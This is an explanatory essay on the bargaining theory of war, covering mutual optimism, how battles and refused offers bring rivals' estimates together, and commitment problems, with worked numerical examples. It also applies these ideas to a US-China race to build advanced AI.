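# Racing and fighting as processes that reveal relative strength and correct optimism

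## How disagreement about relative strength blocks a deal

The bargaining theory of war, a branch of political science, treats war as a failed negotiation. If two states want the same territory and fighting over it would badly hurt both, there should be some way to divide it that both prefer to fighting. Theorists ask what kept them from agreeing on one. According to *Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan 2025), the theory took shape in the mid-1990s and in widely used textbooks has since replaced the older view that states fight because they value victory more than what they lose by fighting. One common explanation for the failure is that both sides expected to win. If that is right, war may correct the error that caused it, since both sides learn from battles who is stronger. Scholars have recently begun to apply the same reasoning to the competition between governments over artificial intelligence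 (AI).

The German sociologist Georg Simmel described this idea in *The Sociology of Conflict* in 1904, long before the theory. He considered people who fight as a means to something else, such as a possession or the submission of an enemy, and set aside those who fight because they enjoy it. People who fight as a means have no reason to do so if they can get the same thing another way. Simmel thought that exact knowledge of the two sides' comparative strength would best prevent such a fight, but that they can very often get this knowledge only by "the actual fighting out of the conflict". Relative strength here means how likely each rival is to win if they carry the contest to its end.

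In *The Causes of War* (1973), the Australian historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin when two nations disagree about their relative strength and usually end when they agree about it. He called war "a dispute about measurements", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quoted at the time. Blainey also concluded that a clear preponderance of power keeps the peace better than an even balance does, which fits his argument because a large difference in strength is harder to misjudge. In *The Paradoxes of War*, a review of the book's 2025 edition, Lehmann quotes Blainey's finding that most nations went to war with "an unjustified degree of optimism" and cites Vladimir Putin's expectations of a quick victory in Ukraine in 2022 as a classic example.

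### The arithmetic of a deal

A small model shows how much disagreement it takes to rule out a deal. Two rivals contend for a prize of size 1, and the winner takes all of it. Rival 1 puts its own chance of winning at p₁ and expects the contest to cost it c₁, measured as a share of the prize. Rival 2 has its own p₂ and c₂. For a rival who cares only about the average result, fighting is worth p − c, and it will turn down any settlement that gives it less. A settlement here is an agreement that ends or limits the contest before a decisive outcome, the point at which one rival has won and no longer needs the other's consent. The prize is large enough to meet both demands only if

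(p₁ − c₁) + (p₂ − c₂) ≤ 1, which is the same as p₁ + p₂ ≤ 1 + c₁ + c₂.

The bargaining range is the set of settlements that both rivals prefer to carrying on. If the rivals agree about their chances, their estimates of their own chances of winning, p₁ and p₂, add up to 1. The range is then as wide as their combined costs of carrying on, so any cost at all leaves room for a deal. Mutual optimism means that the two estimates add up to more than 1. It rules out a deal only when the excess over 1 is greater than the combined costs.

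In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the article most of this literature builds on, James Fearon (1995) considers two people bargaining over 100 dollars. They can agree on a split, or each can pay 20 dollars to fight for the whole sum. If each has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 20 = 30 dollars to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30. If each is instead certain of winning, each expects 80 dollars from fighting, and no split of 100 can give both that much. If each believes they have a 65% chance, each demands at least 45 dollars, and they can still agree. At 75%, each demands at least 55 and they cannot agree, even though fighting still costs each of them 20 dollars.

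Disagreement can block a deal even when only one rival thinks it is the favourite. *Mutual Optimism and War* (Fey and Ramsay, 2007) points out in a note that the two estimates need only be inconsistent with each other. If one rival puts its chance of winning at 45%, the other puts its own at 60%, and fighting would cost each of them only 2 out of a prize of 100, they will demand at least 43 and 58. These demands add up to 101, so no division of the prize satisfies both.

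New technology can make the problem worse. Branislav Slantchev (2014) shows this in *Rationalist Theories of War* by rearranging the condition. Suppose that rival 1 will win 90% of the time if an untested weapon works and 30% of the time if it doesn't. Rival 1 is 80% sure that it works, while rival 2 thinks the chance is 20%. The gap in confidence (0.6) times the difference the weapon makes (also 0.6) is 0.36, and the two rivals' costs must add up to at least that much before any deal is possible. If the weapon could only raise rival 1's odds from 50% to 60%, the same disagreement would require combined costs of just 0.06.

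Risk aversion, like the costs of fighting, leaves room for a deal. Most people are risk-averse, meaning that they would rather have 50 for certain than toss a coin for 100. Fearon points out that two risk-averse rivals who agree about the odds can find a deal even when fighting is free. In a simple model, a sum x is worth √x to the person who gets it, so the whole prize of 100 is worth 10. A rival who gives itself an 80% chance of winning values the fight at 0.8 × 10 = 8, the same as a certain 64. It therefore demands 64, where a rival indifferent to risk would demand 80. Two risk-averse rivals with this much confidence demand 128 between them and cannot agree. If each gives itself a 70% chance instead, each values the fight at 7 and demands 49. The total is 98, so a deal exists even though their estimates add up to 140% and fighting is free. The limit for two equally confident rivals is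 a little under 71%.

This depends on leaders who dislike gambling with their states. Fearon thinks that a safe assumption, with Hitler as a possible exception.

### Why rivals do not simply compare notes

Fearon centred the field on the puzzle of why two sides go to war instead of striking a deal first. Both know beforehand that fighting will do damage, and once the war is over, both can see that they would have been better off with the same final terms and none of the destruction.

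Saying that rivals fought because both expected to win leaves their disagreement unexplained. There is only one true probability that a given side will prevail, and rational leaders know this even when they disagree about what it is. Theorists usually assume a common prior, meaning that rivals would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information. On that assumption, any disagreement must come from private information, which is what one rival knows about its own strength or resolve and the other does not. The rivals could pool what they know, agree on an estimate and divide the prize accordingly. Blainey had explained the disagreement mostly by national moods and wishful thinking. Fearon accepts that these exist but asks whether clear-headed leaders could also disagree about who would win.

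Fearon argues that states can keep disagreeing about their relative strength because each has a reason to misrepresent what it knows. A weak state that admits its weakness gets worse terms, so it will claim to be strong. Its opponent expects this claim and ignores it. In Fearon's model, when a state loses nothing by making a statement, its opponent makes the same demand whatever the state says.

Strong states sometimes have a motive to hide their strength. Fearon recounts that on the eve of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders believed they could almost certainly beat Japan, and most European observers agreed. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50 percent if it attacked at once, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances added up to nearly 150 percent. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much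 a decade of reform and training had improved an army that few outsiders had seen fight. They were willing to compromise, and might have got better terms by sharing this information. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing account of how Japan meant to win would have helped Russia prepare.

Slantchev tells a similar story about Korea in 1950. American pilots and intelligence services looked for signs that China was about to intervene and found none, so American forces crossed into the North. China had moved more than 300,000 soldiers there, marching at night. Revealing these soldiers would probably have kept the Americans out, but it would also have exposed the soldiers to an air force that China could not match.

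In such cases the rivals need a hard-to-fake signal (the war literature calls it "nonmanipulable"), meaning evidence of strength that a weak rival cannot produce at will. Military manoeuvres can provide one, since badly trained troops will perform badly in them. A rival can also screen its opponent by making offers that only a weaker opponent would accept, so that a refusal reveals strength. Both methods are risky, because manoeuvres give away information that the opponent can use and a refused offer may start a war.

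Overconfidence means rating one's own chances higher than the available evidence supports. Mutual optimism does not require overconfidence. The Japanese and Russian estimates could not both have been right, but each side might have reasoned soundly from the evidence it had. Scholars disagree about how far sound reasoning can sustain such conflicting estimates. Fey and Ramsay argue that where war needs the consent of both sides, a rational rival should lower its estimate of its own chances when it sees that the other is ready to fight, and should therefore settle.

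Fearon also corrects Blainey by pointing out that two states can agree completely about who would win and still fight, because the bargaining range depends on how much each side minds fighting as well as on the odds. If one state does not know how much the other minds fighting, its best strategy will often be to ask for a lot and accept some chance of war. Fearon's other main explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would like fails because one of them could not be trusted to keep it later, for instance after it has grown stronger. This can happen even when neither side lacks information. He finds a third explanation, that some prizes cannot be divided, less convincing because states can usually even things up with money or concessions elsewhere.

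So knowledge of relative strength is at best part of the cure for war. But when disagreement about strength blocks a deal and talk cannot resolve it, Simmel's remark offers a grim hope that fighting may produce convergence, meaning that the rivals' estimates of how the contest would end move closer together. Political scientists have built formal models of how that happens.

### What winning and settling could mean in AI

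Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply Fearon's argument to the United States and China. AI capability is harder to count than planes and missiles, existing ways of assessing it are imprecise, and the two governments may well disagree about how it affects the balance of power. They could enter a war with each believing that its chances were good. Secrecy makes capability even harder to assess. A rival can usually try out a frontier model, one of the most capable AI models at a given time, once its developer has released it, but not an internal model, which the developer has trained and may be using but has not released. Internal models are therefore the kind of private information that Fearon's theory requires.

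It is less clear what the prize is. President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted by Rendall and colleagues, does not define it. On the most dramatic view, the first country to build superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than people in nearly every domain, would gain a decisive strategic advantage and could dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, hold that a race makes strategic sense only if superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that losing would be much less frightening if AI gave the winner no such advantage. They also note that a race needs a clearly defined goal, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. For a company, winning might mean only a lasting lead in customers and revenue.

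A deal is easier to reach when the loser shares in the benefits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each race or pause, and includes a winner's advantage W that runs from 0 (the loser shares fully in the benefits) to 1 (winner takes all). If we add W to the bargaining formula, the rivals are contending only over that share of the prize, so a deal exists when W(p₁ + p₂ − 1) ≤ c₁ + c₂. Two rivals who each put their chance of winning at 75% and face costs of 0.2 each cannot agree if W is 1, but they can if W is 0.7.

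Racing may also do harm beyond its financial cost. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a race can end in a safe win, a safe loss or a catastrophe that ruins both sides, and they put the risk of catastrophe at 15%. If a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good, that risk alone adds about 0.15 to the expected harm of racing for each rival. If it is five times as bad, the risk adds 0.75, which would leave room for a deal between even very optimistic rivals. But the rivals have to believe in the danger, and the deal has to remove it. A mutual pause or a joint slowdown might do so, but an agreement to share the profits while both sides build as fast as before would not.

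War destroys things, but an AI developer sells products while it races. If those sales more than pay for the race, and the rivals give little weight to the danger, then c₁ + c₂ could fall below zero, and the rivals would have nothing to bargain over even if they agreed perfectly about who is ahead. Any settlement also has to last. A state on the verge of a decisive advantage would have to convince its rival that it would not exploit that advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) models this commitment problem by adapting Fearon's work on signalling.

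Without battles to settle who is stronger, AI rivals can compare themselves using benchmarks (standard tests that score models on the same tasks), product releases and occasional leaks about training runs. It is unclear whether this evidence can bring their estimates together, as battles can in a war, before one of them wins and a settlement is no longer possible. Even if it can, it is far from obvious that a government or company that learns it is behind will want to negotiate, since it may decide to speed up its AI development instead.

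## The case that fighting teaches rivals enough to settle

The bargaining formula treats a war as a single gamble, but real wars last months or years, and governments can make each other offers at any point. Most of the formal models that allow for this appeared between 2000 and 2004. In these models, the rivals usually settle before either collapses.

### From one gamble to a running negotiation

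Nearly all wars end because the states fighting them agree to stop, although they could have fought on. Wagner (2000) starts from this fact in *Bargaining and War*. A theory of war therefore has to explain why states must fight before they agree, and it cannot do so if it looks only at the choice between war and peace on the eve of war. So Wagner treats war as part of the bargaining.

He also complained that the gamble in earlier models is ambiguous. Wikisum's *Wagner*, a page of graduate students' notes on the article, quotes the passage. The gamble may stand for a purely military contest that continues until one state can no longer fight, but few historical wars look like that. Or it may stand for whatever terms and costs the states expect to end up with after further bargaining. That fits real wars, but then the model doesn't explain where those expectations come from. Fearon's 1995 article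 treats war as a single fight for the whole sum, which assumes that bargaining ends when the war begins.

Wagner borrowed the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's distinction between absolute war, in which each side fights to disarm the other completely, and real war, which usually stops short of that. In a real war, commanders can plan operations to change how the enemy expects the rest of the war to go, even if those operations bring the enemy no closer to defeat. Wagner compared such limited fighting to "an experiment that allows states to test competing hypotheses" about how an absolute war would end. A government that expected to win most battles and then loses most of them has evidence against its estimate.

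To make this precise, Wagner proposed a game in which rivals take turns making offers while risking a breakdown in bargaining. According to Slantchev (2002), *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*, Wagner did not analyse the game. Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner solved a model of this kind in 2002, in which an attacker and a defender alternate between negotiating and fighting. Each battle uses up resources, and a state whose resources fall below a threshold loses the war.

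The attacker in this model makes all the offers without knowing how likely the defender is to win a battle. It therefore screens the defender by opening with harsh terms. A strong defender refuses them and fights to show that it need not concede so much. In *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War*, Filson and Werner (2007) acknowledged that the settings they had studied were simple. The case they solved in 2002, for example, allows at most two battles and only two types of defender.

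### A war in which every battle moves the front

Slantchev (2003), in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations*, removed the limit on the number of battles and let both sides make offers. Two rivals contend for a stream of benefits, such as the revenue of a province. The military position is the number of objectives, out of N, that rival 1 holds. Rival 1 makes the first offer. If rival 2 refuses it, they fight one battle over one objective, both bear the cost of another period of war, and rival 2 makes the next offer. Rival 1 wins each battle with probability p, gaining one objective if it wins and losing one if it does not. The war ends when rival 1 holds no objectives and gets nothing, or holds all N and takes everything.

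Small advantages in battle add up in a war like this. Suppose N is 10 and the war starts at position 5. By the standard formula for such a process, a rival that wins 55% of its battles would win a fight to the finish about 73% of the time, and one that wins 70% would do so about 99% of the time. Rivals who disagree slightly about their chances of winning each battle may therefore disagree a great deal about their chances of winning the war.

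If both rivals know p, however, they do not fight. Slantchev finds exactly one equilibrium (a set of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing its own) where offers depend only on the current position and nobody delays. In it, rival 2 accepts the first offer. The luck of battle does not cause war by itself, because both sides can allow for it when they set their terms.

To get fighting, the model needs private information. Rival 2 knows p and rival 1 does not. Rival 1 thinks that its opponent may be weak, moderately strong or strong, and it gives each type a starting probability. It then updates these by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. After v wins in n battles, its probability for each type is proportional to

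(starting probability of that type) × pᵛ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵛ,

where p is rival 1's chance of winning a battle against an opponent of that type. The order of the wins and losses makes no difference.

### How far battles move an estimate

Suppose that rival 1 wins a battle 70% of the time against a weak opponent, 50% of the time against a moderately strong one and 30% of the time against a strong one. Rival 1 thinks its opponent is weak with probability 0.6, moderately strong with probability 0.3 and strong with probability 0.1. It therefore estimates its chance of winning a battle as 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.60. The opponent is in fact strong, and knows that its own chance of winning is 0.70.

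In a simple example, one last battle decides who gets a prize of 100, regardless of how the earlier battles went, and each side loses 10 by fighting it. The calculation excludes what each side spent on earlier battles, since neither can recover it. Rival 1 will demand at least 60 − 10 = 50, and rival 2 at least 70 − 10 = 60. These demands add up to 110, so there is no deal.

Suppose they fight four battles and rival 1 wins one. The probability of one win and three losses in any particular order is 0.7 × 0.3³ = 0.0189 against a weak opponent, 0.5⁴ = 0.0625 against a moderately strong one and 0.3 × 0.7³ = 0.1029 against a strong one. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities gives 0.01134, 0.01875 and 0.01029. Dividing each product by their sum gives rival 1's new beliefs. The same steps work for three wins in ten battles.

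| Rival 1's record | Weak | Moderately strong | Strong | Rival 1's estimate of its own chances | Sum of minimum demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any battle | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.600 | 110.0 |
| 1 win in 4 | 28% | 46% | 25% | 0.505 | 100.5 |
| 3 wins in 10 | 8% | 52% | 40% | 0.437 | 93.7 |

After four battles, the rivals' combined demands still exceed the prize by half a point. After ten, they total over 6 points less than the prize, so a deal is possible. Since rival 2 never asks for less than 60, a deal becomes possible once rival 1 puts its own chances at 50% or lower. Losing the fifth battle would have been enough, since it would have lowered rival 1's estimate to 46%.

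But battles are noisy evidence. Three wins in ten is the average record against a strong opponent, yet after that record rival 1 still thinks the opponent is more likely to be only moderately strong. If it kept winning at that rate, rival 1 would need about forty battles to become 90% sure that the opponent is strong. Luck can also push the estimates apart. Rival 1 has a 9% chance of winning the first two battles against this strong opponent. If it does, its estimate rises to 65%, and the minimum demands add up to 115.

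The simplification about the last battle also leaves out the possibility that the war ends before the rivals have learned enough to settle. In Slantchev's model, losses change the military position as well as beliefs. If rival 1 started at position 5 out of 10 and the war lasted ten battles, three wins and seven losses would leave it at position 1, one loss from total defeat. If the war had only six positions and started in the middle, the same results would have ended it before the tenth battle. Whether rivals learn enough in time depends on how many losses the weaker one can take before total defeat.

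### What a refusal reveals

The example also leaves out learning from refusals. Rivals can learn from what their opponent offers, accepts and turns down, and Slantchev argues that they learn more this way than from battles. He thinks Wagner overstated how informative battles are, because the "fog of war" makes any military event hard to interpret.

Battle results are hard to fake. A weak army can bluff by refusing an offer as a strong one would, but it can't keep winning like a strong one. Battles alone, however, only make some types of opponent less likely and never rule any out. A refusal can rule out the weak type completely if rival 1 finds an offer that every weak opponent would accept.

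The same numbers show why rival 1 would want to try this. Suppose it can make one offer before the deciding battle. A weak opponent has a 30% chance of winning and would accept 20, a moderately strong one would accept 40, and a strong one would hold out for 60.

- If rival 1 offers 60, every type accepts and it keeps 40.
- If it offers 40, only a strong opponent refuses. Rival 1 gets 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56 on average.
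- If it offers 20, only a weak opponent accepts. Rival 1 gets 0.6 × 80 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 20 = 62 on average.

Fighting without making any offer is worth 50 to rival 1, so it does best by offering 20, even though that carries a 40% risk of war. A generous offer would avoid that risk, but it would give too much away to an opponent that is probably weak.

Now suppose talks can resume after a refusal. If rival 1 is confident that a weak opponent would have taken the 20, it now sees a 75% chance that its opponent is moderately strong and a 25% chance that it is strong. Rival 1's estimate of its own chances drops from 60% to 45%, and the minimum demands add up to 95. That one refusal moves the estimate further than the four battles did. If rival 1 then loses a single battle, its estimate falls to 43.6%, almost exactly where ten battles had left it.

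A weak opponent can also foresee that rival 1's best next offer after a refusal is 40, which gives it a reason to turn down the 20 and wait. But a battle follows each refusal, and the weak opponent may be deterred because the battle will harm it and it will probably lose. In Slantchev's view, this is why states sometimes need force to change each other's minds. The violence persuades indirectly, because a willingness to bear it separates strong opponents from weak ones that only claim to be strong.

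His 2003 article derived a sequence of offers and battles from this. Rival 1 opens with an offer that only a weak opponent accepts. If rival 2 refuses, they fight a battle. A moderately strong rival 2 then makes an offer that rival 1 accepts, while a strong one shows its strength by demanding something rival 1 is bound to refuse. After that refusal they fight again, and rival 1, now sure its opponent is strong, offers terms that a strong opponent will accept.

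Two battles are enough if both sides care sufficiently about the future. In the notes to a talk with the same title as the article, Slantchev (2003) explained that rival 1 plans its offers by working backwards. It works out what it would have to concede to a strong opponent after some fighting, treats that as its upper limit, and then looks for a lower offer that a weak opponent would accept rather than bluff.

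Slantchev suggests that governments avoid peace talks during a war partly because offers reveal so much. He acknowledges that his model exaggerates the effect somewhat, because it requires a rival that refuses an offer to make its own.

### The 2006 correction

Slantchev (2006) published a correction to *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* after Yoji Sekiya alerted him that this sequence rested on an error. The error is in the second step, where a moderately strong opponent makes an acceptable offer and a strong one does not. The article calculated what rival 1 would accept by averaging its odds against the two types. But if only a moderately strong opponent makes an acceptable offer, rival 1 can tell from the offer which type it is facing. Rival 1 would then use its better odds against that type and hold out for more. A patient opponent would rather pretend to be strong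 than accept such terms, which invalidated the rest of the proof.

Slantchev found that what the rivals do instead depends on how patient they are. Very impatient opponents of every type make the same acceptable demand and settle. With moderate patience, the original pattern can occur, but it may not exist for some values of the model's parameters. When the rivals are very patient, all types of rival 2 make demands they know rival 1 will refuse, then wait for rival 1 to make a better offer.

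His numerical example shows how strong the temptation to wait can be. Rival 1 wins 75% of battles against a moderately strong opponent and 15% against a strong one, and it thinks there is a 10% chance that it faces the strong one. Winning a battle lowers that probability to about 2%, and losing one raises it to 27%. The war has ten positions and stands at 6. When it is rival 2's turn to make an offer, a moderately strong rival 2 can expect 56% of the benefits if it makes an absurd demand and waits, but only 26% if it makes an honest one. When it is rival 1's turn, an offer that only the moderately strong type accepts is worth 34% to rival 1 on average, compared with 32% for an offer that satisfies the strong type at once.

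According to Slantchev, all of the paper's substantive conclusions survive. This holds up well for convergence, since rival 1 still learns from battles and refusals, and the war still ends once its beliefs have moved far enough. The claim that negotiation is more informative than battle needs to be read more narrowly than in 2003. Strong and moderately strong opponents make the same demand when rivals are patient, so in negotiation rival 1 learns only from what its opponent turns down, not from what it asks for. Learning can also take longer. In the corrected example with three types, the rivals may fight three battles before they settle, one more than the original proof allowed.

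### Settling before anyone expects to lose

According to Slantchev's principle of convergence, fighting stops being useful once the rivals can learn nothing more from it. This requires only that they roughly agree on how likely the different outcomes are, not that they agree on who will win. Several earlier writers he cites thought a ceasefire required more than this, namely a clear military trend.

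In the worked example, a deal becomes possible when rival 1 puts its chances of winning at 50% and rival 2 puts its own at 70%. Neither expects to lose, and their estimates still add up to 120%, but this remaining mutual optimism is no greater than the combined costs of the last battle. Total defeat is rare in the model, as in history, because most losers learn enough to settle first. Slantchev treats the Second World War as an exception, which he attributes partly to the Western allies' fear that accepting anything less than Germany's unconditional surrender might split them from the Soviet Union.

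Neither side has to expect victory for a war to start, or defeat for it to end. Suppose the opponent in the example is weak. The two sides' estimates of their own chances are then 60% and 30%, which add up to less than 100%, and their minimum demands add up to only 70, which leaves plenty of room for a deal. But the weak opponent knows that rival 1 may take it for a stronger one, so it may fight for a while to get better terms before it settles. Slantchev uses this to explain why weak states sometimes fight much stronger ones. He concludes that the old puzzle of how both sides could expect to win may be less relevant than scholars had supposed.

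This complicates the idea that fighting corrects mutual optimism. When the opponent is weak, the rivals are not mutually optimistic, and they fight over how to divide the gains from peace. But fighting is still worthwhile because rival 1 is uncertain, and the war still ends when rival 1 has learned enough.

This uncertainty gives weak opponents more than they would get if everyone knew their strength. It hurts strong opponents, who have to endure a delay to prove themselves, and it leaves rival 1 worse off too. So Slantchev expects powerful states to look for ways to reveal their strength and weaker ones to oppose this. In Fearon's account of Japan in 1904, by contrast, a state that was stronger than others believed had reasons not to reveal it. The accounts differ because nothing that rival 2 reveals in Slantchev's model helps rival 1 fight better.

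Slantchev also finds that although Rival 1 demands more after winning a battle, both sides' desire to avoid further losses outweighs the increase in demands. This addresses an older worry that victories delay peace because the winning side keeps asking for more. Because winning strengthens its demands, a state would rather win a battle just before it negotiates, which would explain the scramble for position that often precedes an armistice.

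Slantchev expects wars to last longer when the possible types of opponent differ widely in strength, because rivals have more to learn. In his model, patience also lengthens wars by making rivals more willing to hold out for better terms, although theorists usually think that caring about the future helps rivals to cooperate. He offers several such predictions for statistical testing. He also finds versions of his principle in models with different rules, including one by Smith and Stam in which rivals learn from battles alone.

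### Doubts about resolve and doubts about power

All of these models assume that rival 1 is unsure how strong its opponent is. It might instead be unsure of its opponent's resolve, meaning how much the opponent minds the costs of fighting. Robert Powell compared the two cases in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004). In his model, one state makes all the offers and its opponent has private information. If the opponent keeps refusing, the two sides fight, and each round carries some risk that one of them will collapse. The state making the offers improves them step by step. Opponents with the most to fear from the war accept early, and the others hold out for better terms. Slantchev notes as a limitation of an earlier version that the state making the offers can only grow more pessimistic, because its military position never improves.

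How much fighting the model produces depends on what the state doesn't know. *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (Fearon and Jin, 2021), which extends Powell's analysis, summarises his two results. If the state is unsure about the cost of delay, the chance of any battle shrinks towards zero as the state can make more offers before the first battle. If it is unsure about military strength, the two sides may have to fight at least one battle however many offers come first, and they learn from both offers and battles.

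A small example shows why resolve is the easier problem. Suppose both rivals know that each has a 50% chance of winning a prize of 100. Rival 1's cost of fighting is 10, so a war is worth 40 to it. Rival 2's cost is either 30 or 5, and only rival 2 knows which. Rival 2 would therefore accept 20 if its cost is 30 and 45 if its cost is 5. Rival 1 would like to offer 20 first. But if rival 2 refuses, rival 1 will want to raise its offer to 45 straight away, because it would still keep 55, compared with the 40 it expects from a war. Rival 2 knows this, so it will turn down 20 whatever its cost is. Rival 1 might as well offer 45 at the start, and they never fight.

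Economists know this reasoning as the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who applied it to sellers. A seller who cannot promise to keep the price high will cut it almost at once, since buyers will wait for the cut. Fearon and Jin confirm that the same thing happens in war when the only private information is about costs. The war's expected length shrinks towards zero as the time between offers does.

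When rival 1 is unsure of its opponent's power, it can't safely give way so fast. In the earlier example, a strong opponent wants 60. Conceding that would leave rival 1 with 40, less than the 50 it initially expects from fighting. If it raised its offers quickly, opponents of every type would wait for the 60, and rival 1 would learn nothing from their refusals. It has to fight to get evidence that a weak opponent could not produce.

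Fearon and Jin compare a government bargaining with rebels to someone buying a used car. The seller knows things that affect the car's value to the buyer, so the buyer has to worry about overpaying for a bad one. Similarly, a rebel group's military strength affects what a war would bring the government, though its private dislike of fighting does not. War differs from the car sale in a way that favours learning, because a buyer usually discovers the car's quality only after paying for it, whereas a government finds out about the rebels by fighting them. Fearon and Jin say it is as if the buyer and seller were haggling while driving the car across the country.

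Powell had not worked out how much fighting his model could generate when offers come in quick succession. Fearon and Jin find that doubts about military strength can keep a war going for years under reasonable assumptions, even if the sides can exchange offers as fast as they like. In their model, a government makes offers to rebels who are either weak or strong. Each period of fighting ends in a government victory, a rebel victory or a stalemate, and after a stalemate the government makes another offer. The chance of a negotiated settlement, given that the war is still going on, starts high, falls and later rises again.

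How much the government learns from the fighting depends on whether strong rebels survive more often than weak ones. If both types are equally likely to last another period, the government learns nothing from their survival and has to rely on how they respond to its offers. Fearon and Jin think that survival is often more informative in small rural insurgencies, where the rebels have almost no chance of overthrowing the government and the open question is whether the army can crush them. Suppose that weak rebels have an 80% chance of surviving each year and strong ones always survive. A government that starts out 60% sure that the rebels are weak will be only 33% sure after they have survived five years, even if it learns nothing from their refusals. It then has much more reason to make an offer that strong rebels would accept. Weak rebels who hold out for that offer risk being crushed first.

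## The case that learning does not bring a settlement

Most models in which rivals learn enough from fighting to settle assume that both sides keep any deal they accept. But states have no court to enforce a deal. If a rival can break its promises, a state may learn a lot about that rival's strength and still have good reason to fight on.

### Why accepting an offer can be dangerous

Fearon (2007), in *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, starts by observing that months or years of a war often pass without either side making an offer that the other might accept. The learning models explain this badly, because if battles bring the rivals' estimates together, each battle should prompt a new round of serious talks.

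He argues that a rival reveals its weakness by accepting an offer. If it accepts 20, its opponent learns that it might well take 15 rather than return to war. When nobody can enforce the deal, the opponent will then offer less, which economists call the ratchet effect. A weak rival that expects this will refuse offers it would otherwise have accepted.

Fearon's model is much like the later one by Fearon and Jin, in which a government bargains with rebels who may be weak or strong. But in Fearon's model, the government can change the terms after the rebels accept.

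Suppose the government and the rebels are bargaining over revenue of 100 a year. In a year of war the government gets 40, the rebels get 30 and the fighting wastes the rest. As in the earlier example, weak rebels have an 80% chance of surviving each year and strong ones always survive. Both sides value a payment next year at 90% of the same payment today. Strong rebels can get 30 a year by fighting, so they will not settle for less. Weak rebels would settle for about 10.7 a year, because a long war would probably destroy them. Once the government knows they are weak, it will pay them only that much.

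The government would like to make an offer that only weak rebels accept. Weak rebels who accept get the offer this year and 10.7 a year afterwards, worth about 96 today. If they refuse and survive the year, the government takes them for strong and pays them 30 a year from then on. Refusing is worth 246 to them, even with the risk of destruction. So the first year's offer would have to be about 150, which is more than the whole revenue. But any offer above 30 would also attract strong rebels, since they could take the money for a year and then go back to war. No offer can therefore separate weak rebels from strong ones. If the government could commit to paying the same amount every year for ever, weak rebels would accept a little under 25 a year and strong ones would refuse it.

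Since it cannot bind itself, the government has to learn by fighting. Unless it already thinks the rebels are probably strong, it makes offers it knows they will refuse and waits to see whether they survive. Fearon works out how long this lasts when the government can make offers as often as it likes. With the numbers above, a government that starts 80% sure the rebels are weak makes no serious offer for 6.7 years. It has a 78% chance of destroying a weak group in that time. If the rebels are still there, its confidence that they are weak has fallen to 47%. It then offers 30 a year. Weak rebels can safely accept this because strong rebels accept it too, so accepting does not reveal weakness.

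Learning does end the war in this model, but it is slow and comes only from the fighting. Very little doubt about the rebels' strength is enough to cause a long war. If the government were certain that the rebels were weak, it would offer 10.7 and they would accept at once. If it is almost certain, weak rebels can hold out in the hope of passing for strong ones, and the war lasts about four and a half years on average.

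This depends on how badly weak rebels expect the government to treat them once they reveal that they are weak. Fearon mostly assumes that it will give them as little as possible. If they could count on better terms, offers might again separate weak rebels from strong ones. Fearon and Jin later found a less stark pattern when the government is free to go back to war after the rebels accept. The government may begin with serious offers, then make none for a long time, and then suddenly offer terms that any rebels would take. Fearon and Jin think this fits history better than constant haggling, because warring sides often keep incompatible aims for a long time, whatever happens in battle, and then turn to serious talks fairly abruptly.

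### Waiting for the other side to give in

Langlois and Langlois (2012), in *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, also find long wars without serious bargaining, but they explain these wars without relying on broken promises. In most earlier models the rivals take turns, so a rival that refuses an offer suffers losses while it waits for the next turn, which gives it a reason to accept now. Langlois and Langlois let either side make or accept an offer at any moment. The rivals then stick to extreme demands until they have fought much of the war, each hoping that the other will give in. They become less uncertain about each other as time passes, but do not try to narrow their differences by negotiating.

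A rough calculation shows why a rival might hold out. Suppose it would lose 2 units by fighting for another month and gain 40 if its opponent gave in. Holding out is worthwhile if there is more than a 5% chance that the opponent will give in during that month. If the opponent makes the same calculation, both may keep fighting for a long time.

This seems to contradict the finding that wars end almost at once when offers come quickly and the only private information is about costs. Langlois and Langlois also leave out uncertainty about military capabilities, yet their rivals keep fighting. In a note to *Does the Principle of Convergence Really Hold?*, they argue that very short turns differ from no turns at all, because a rival that has to wait even briefly has a reason to accept early. Both of their rivals also have private information, whereas only the rebels do in Fearon and Jin's model.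 So how quickly rivals settle depends on details of the bargaining that historians can seldom observe, and I would not apply either result to a particular war without knowing those details.

In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado assumes that rivals know each other's strength from the start, but that each suspects the other of being too obstinate to compromise, perhaps out of vengeance. A calculating rival can gain by acting obstinate, so the two may fight until one gives in. Ramos-Mercado finds that in about a quarter of wars one side had ten times the military capacity of the other, and thinks the weaker side probably knew this. This gives the assumption some support, but a side that knows it has fewer weapons may still have private reasons to think it can outlast its opponent.

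### When power is about to shift

Powell (2006) shows in *War as a Commitment Problem* that two states that know everything about each other may still fight if the balance of power is about to change.

Suppose two rivals share a prize that yields 100 a year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of it and give the rest to the winner. Rival 1 has a 40% chance of winning a war this year, but it is growing and will have a 75% chance from next year on. Both rivals know all this. If they fight now, rival 1 can expect 0.4 × 80 = 32 a year and rival 2 can expect 0.6 × 80 = 48. Both would do better with a deal that gave, for example, 42 a year to rival 1 and 58 to rival 2.

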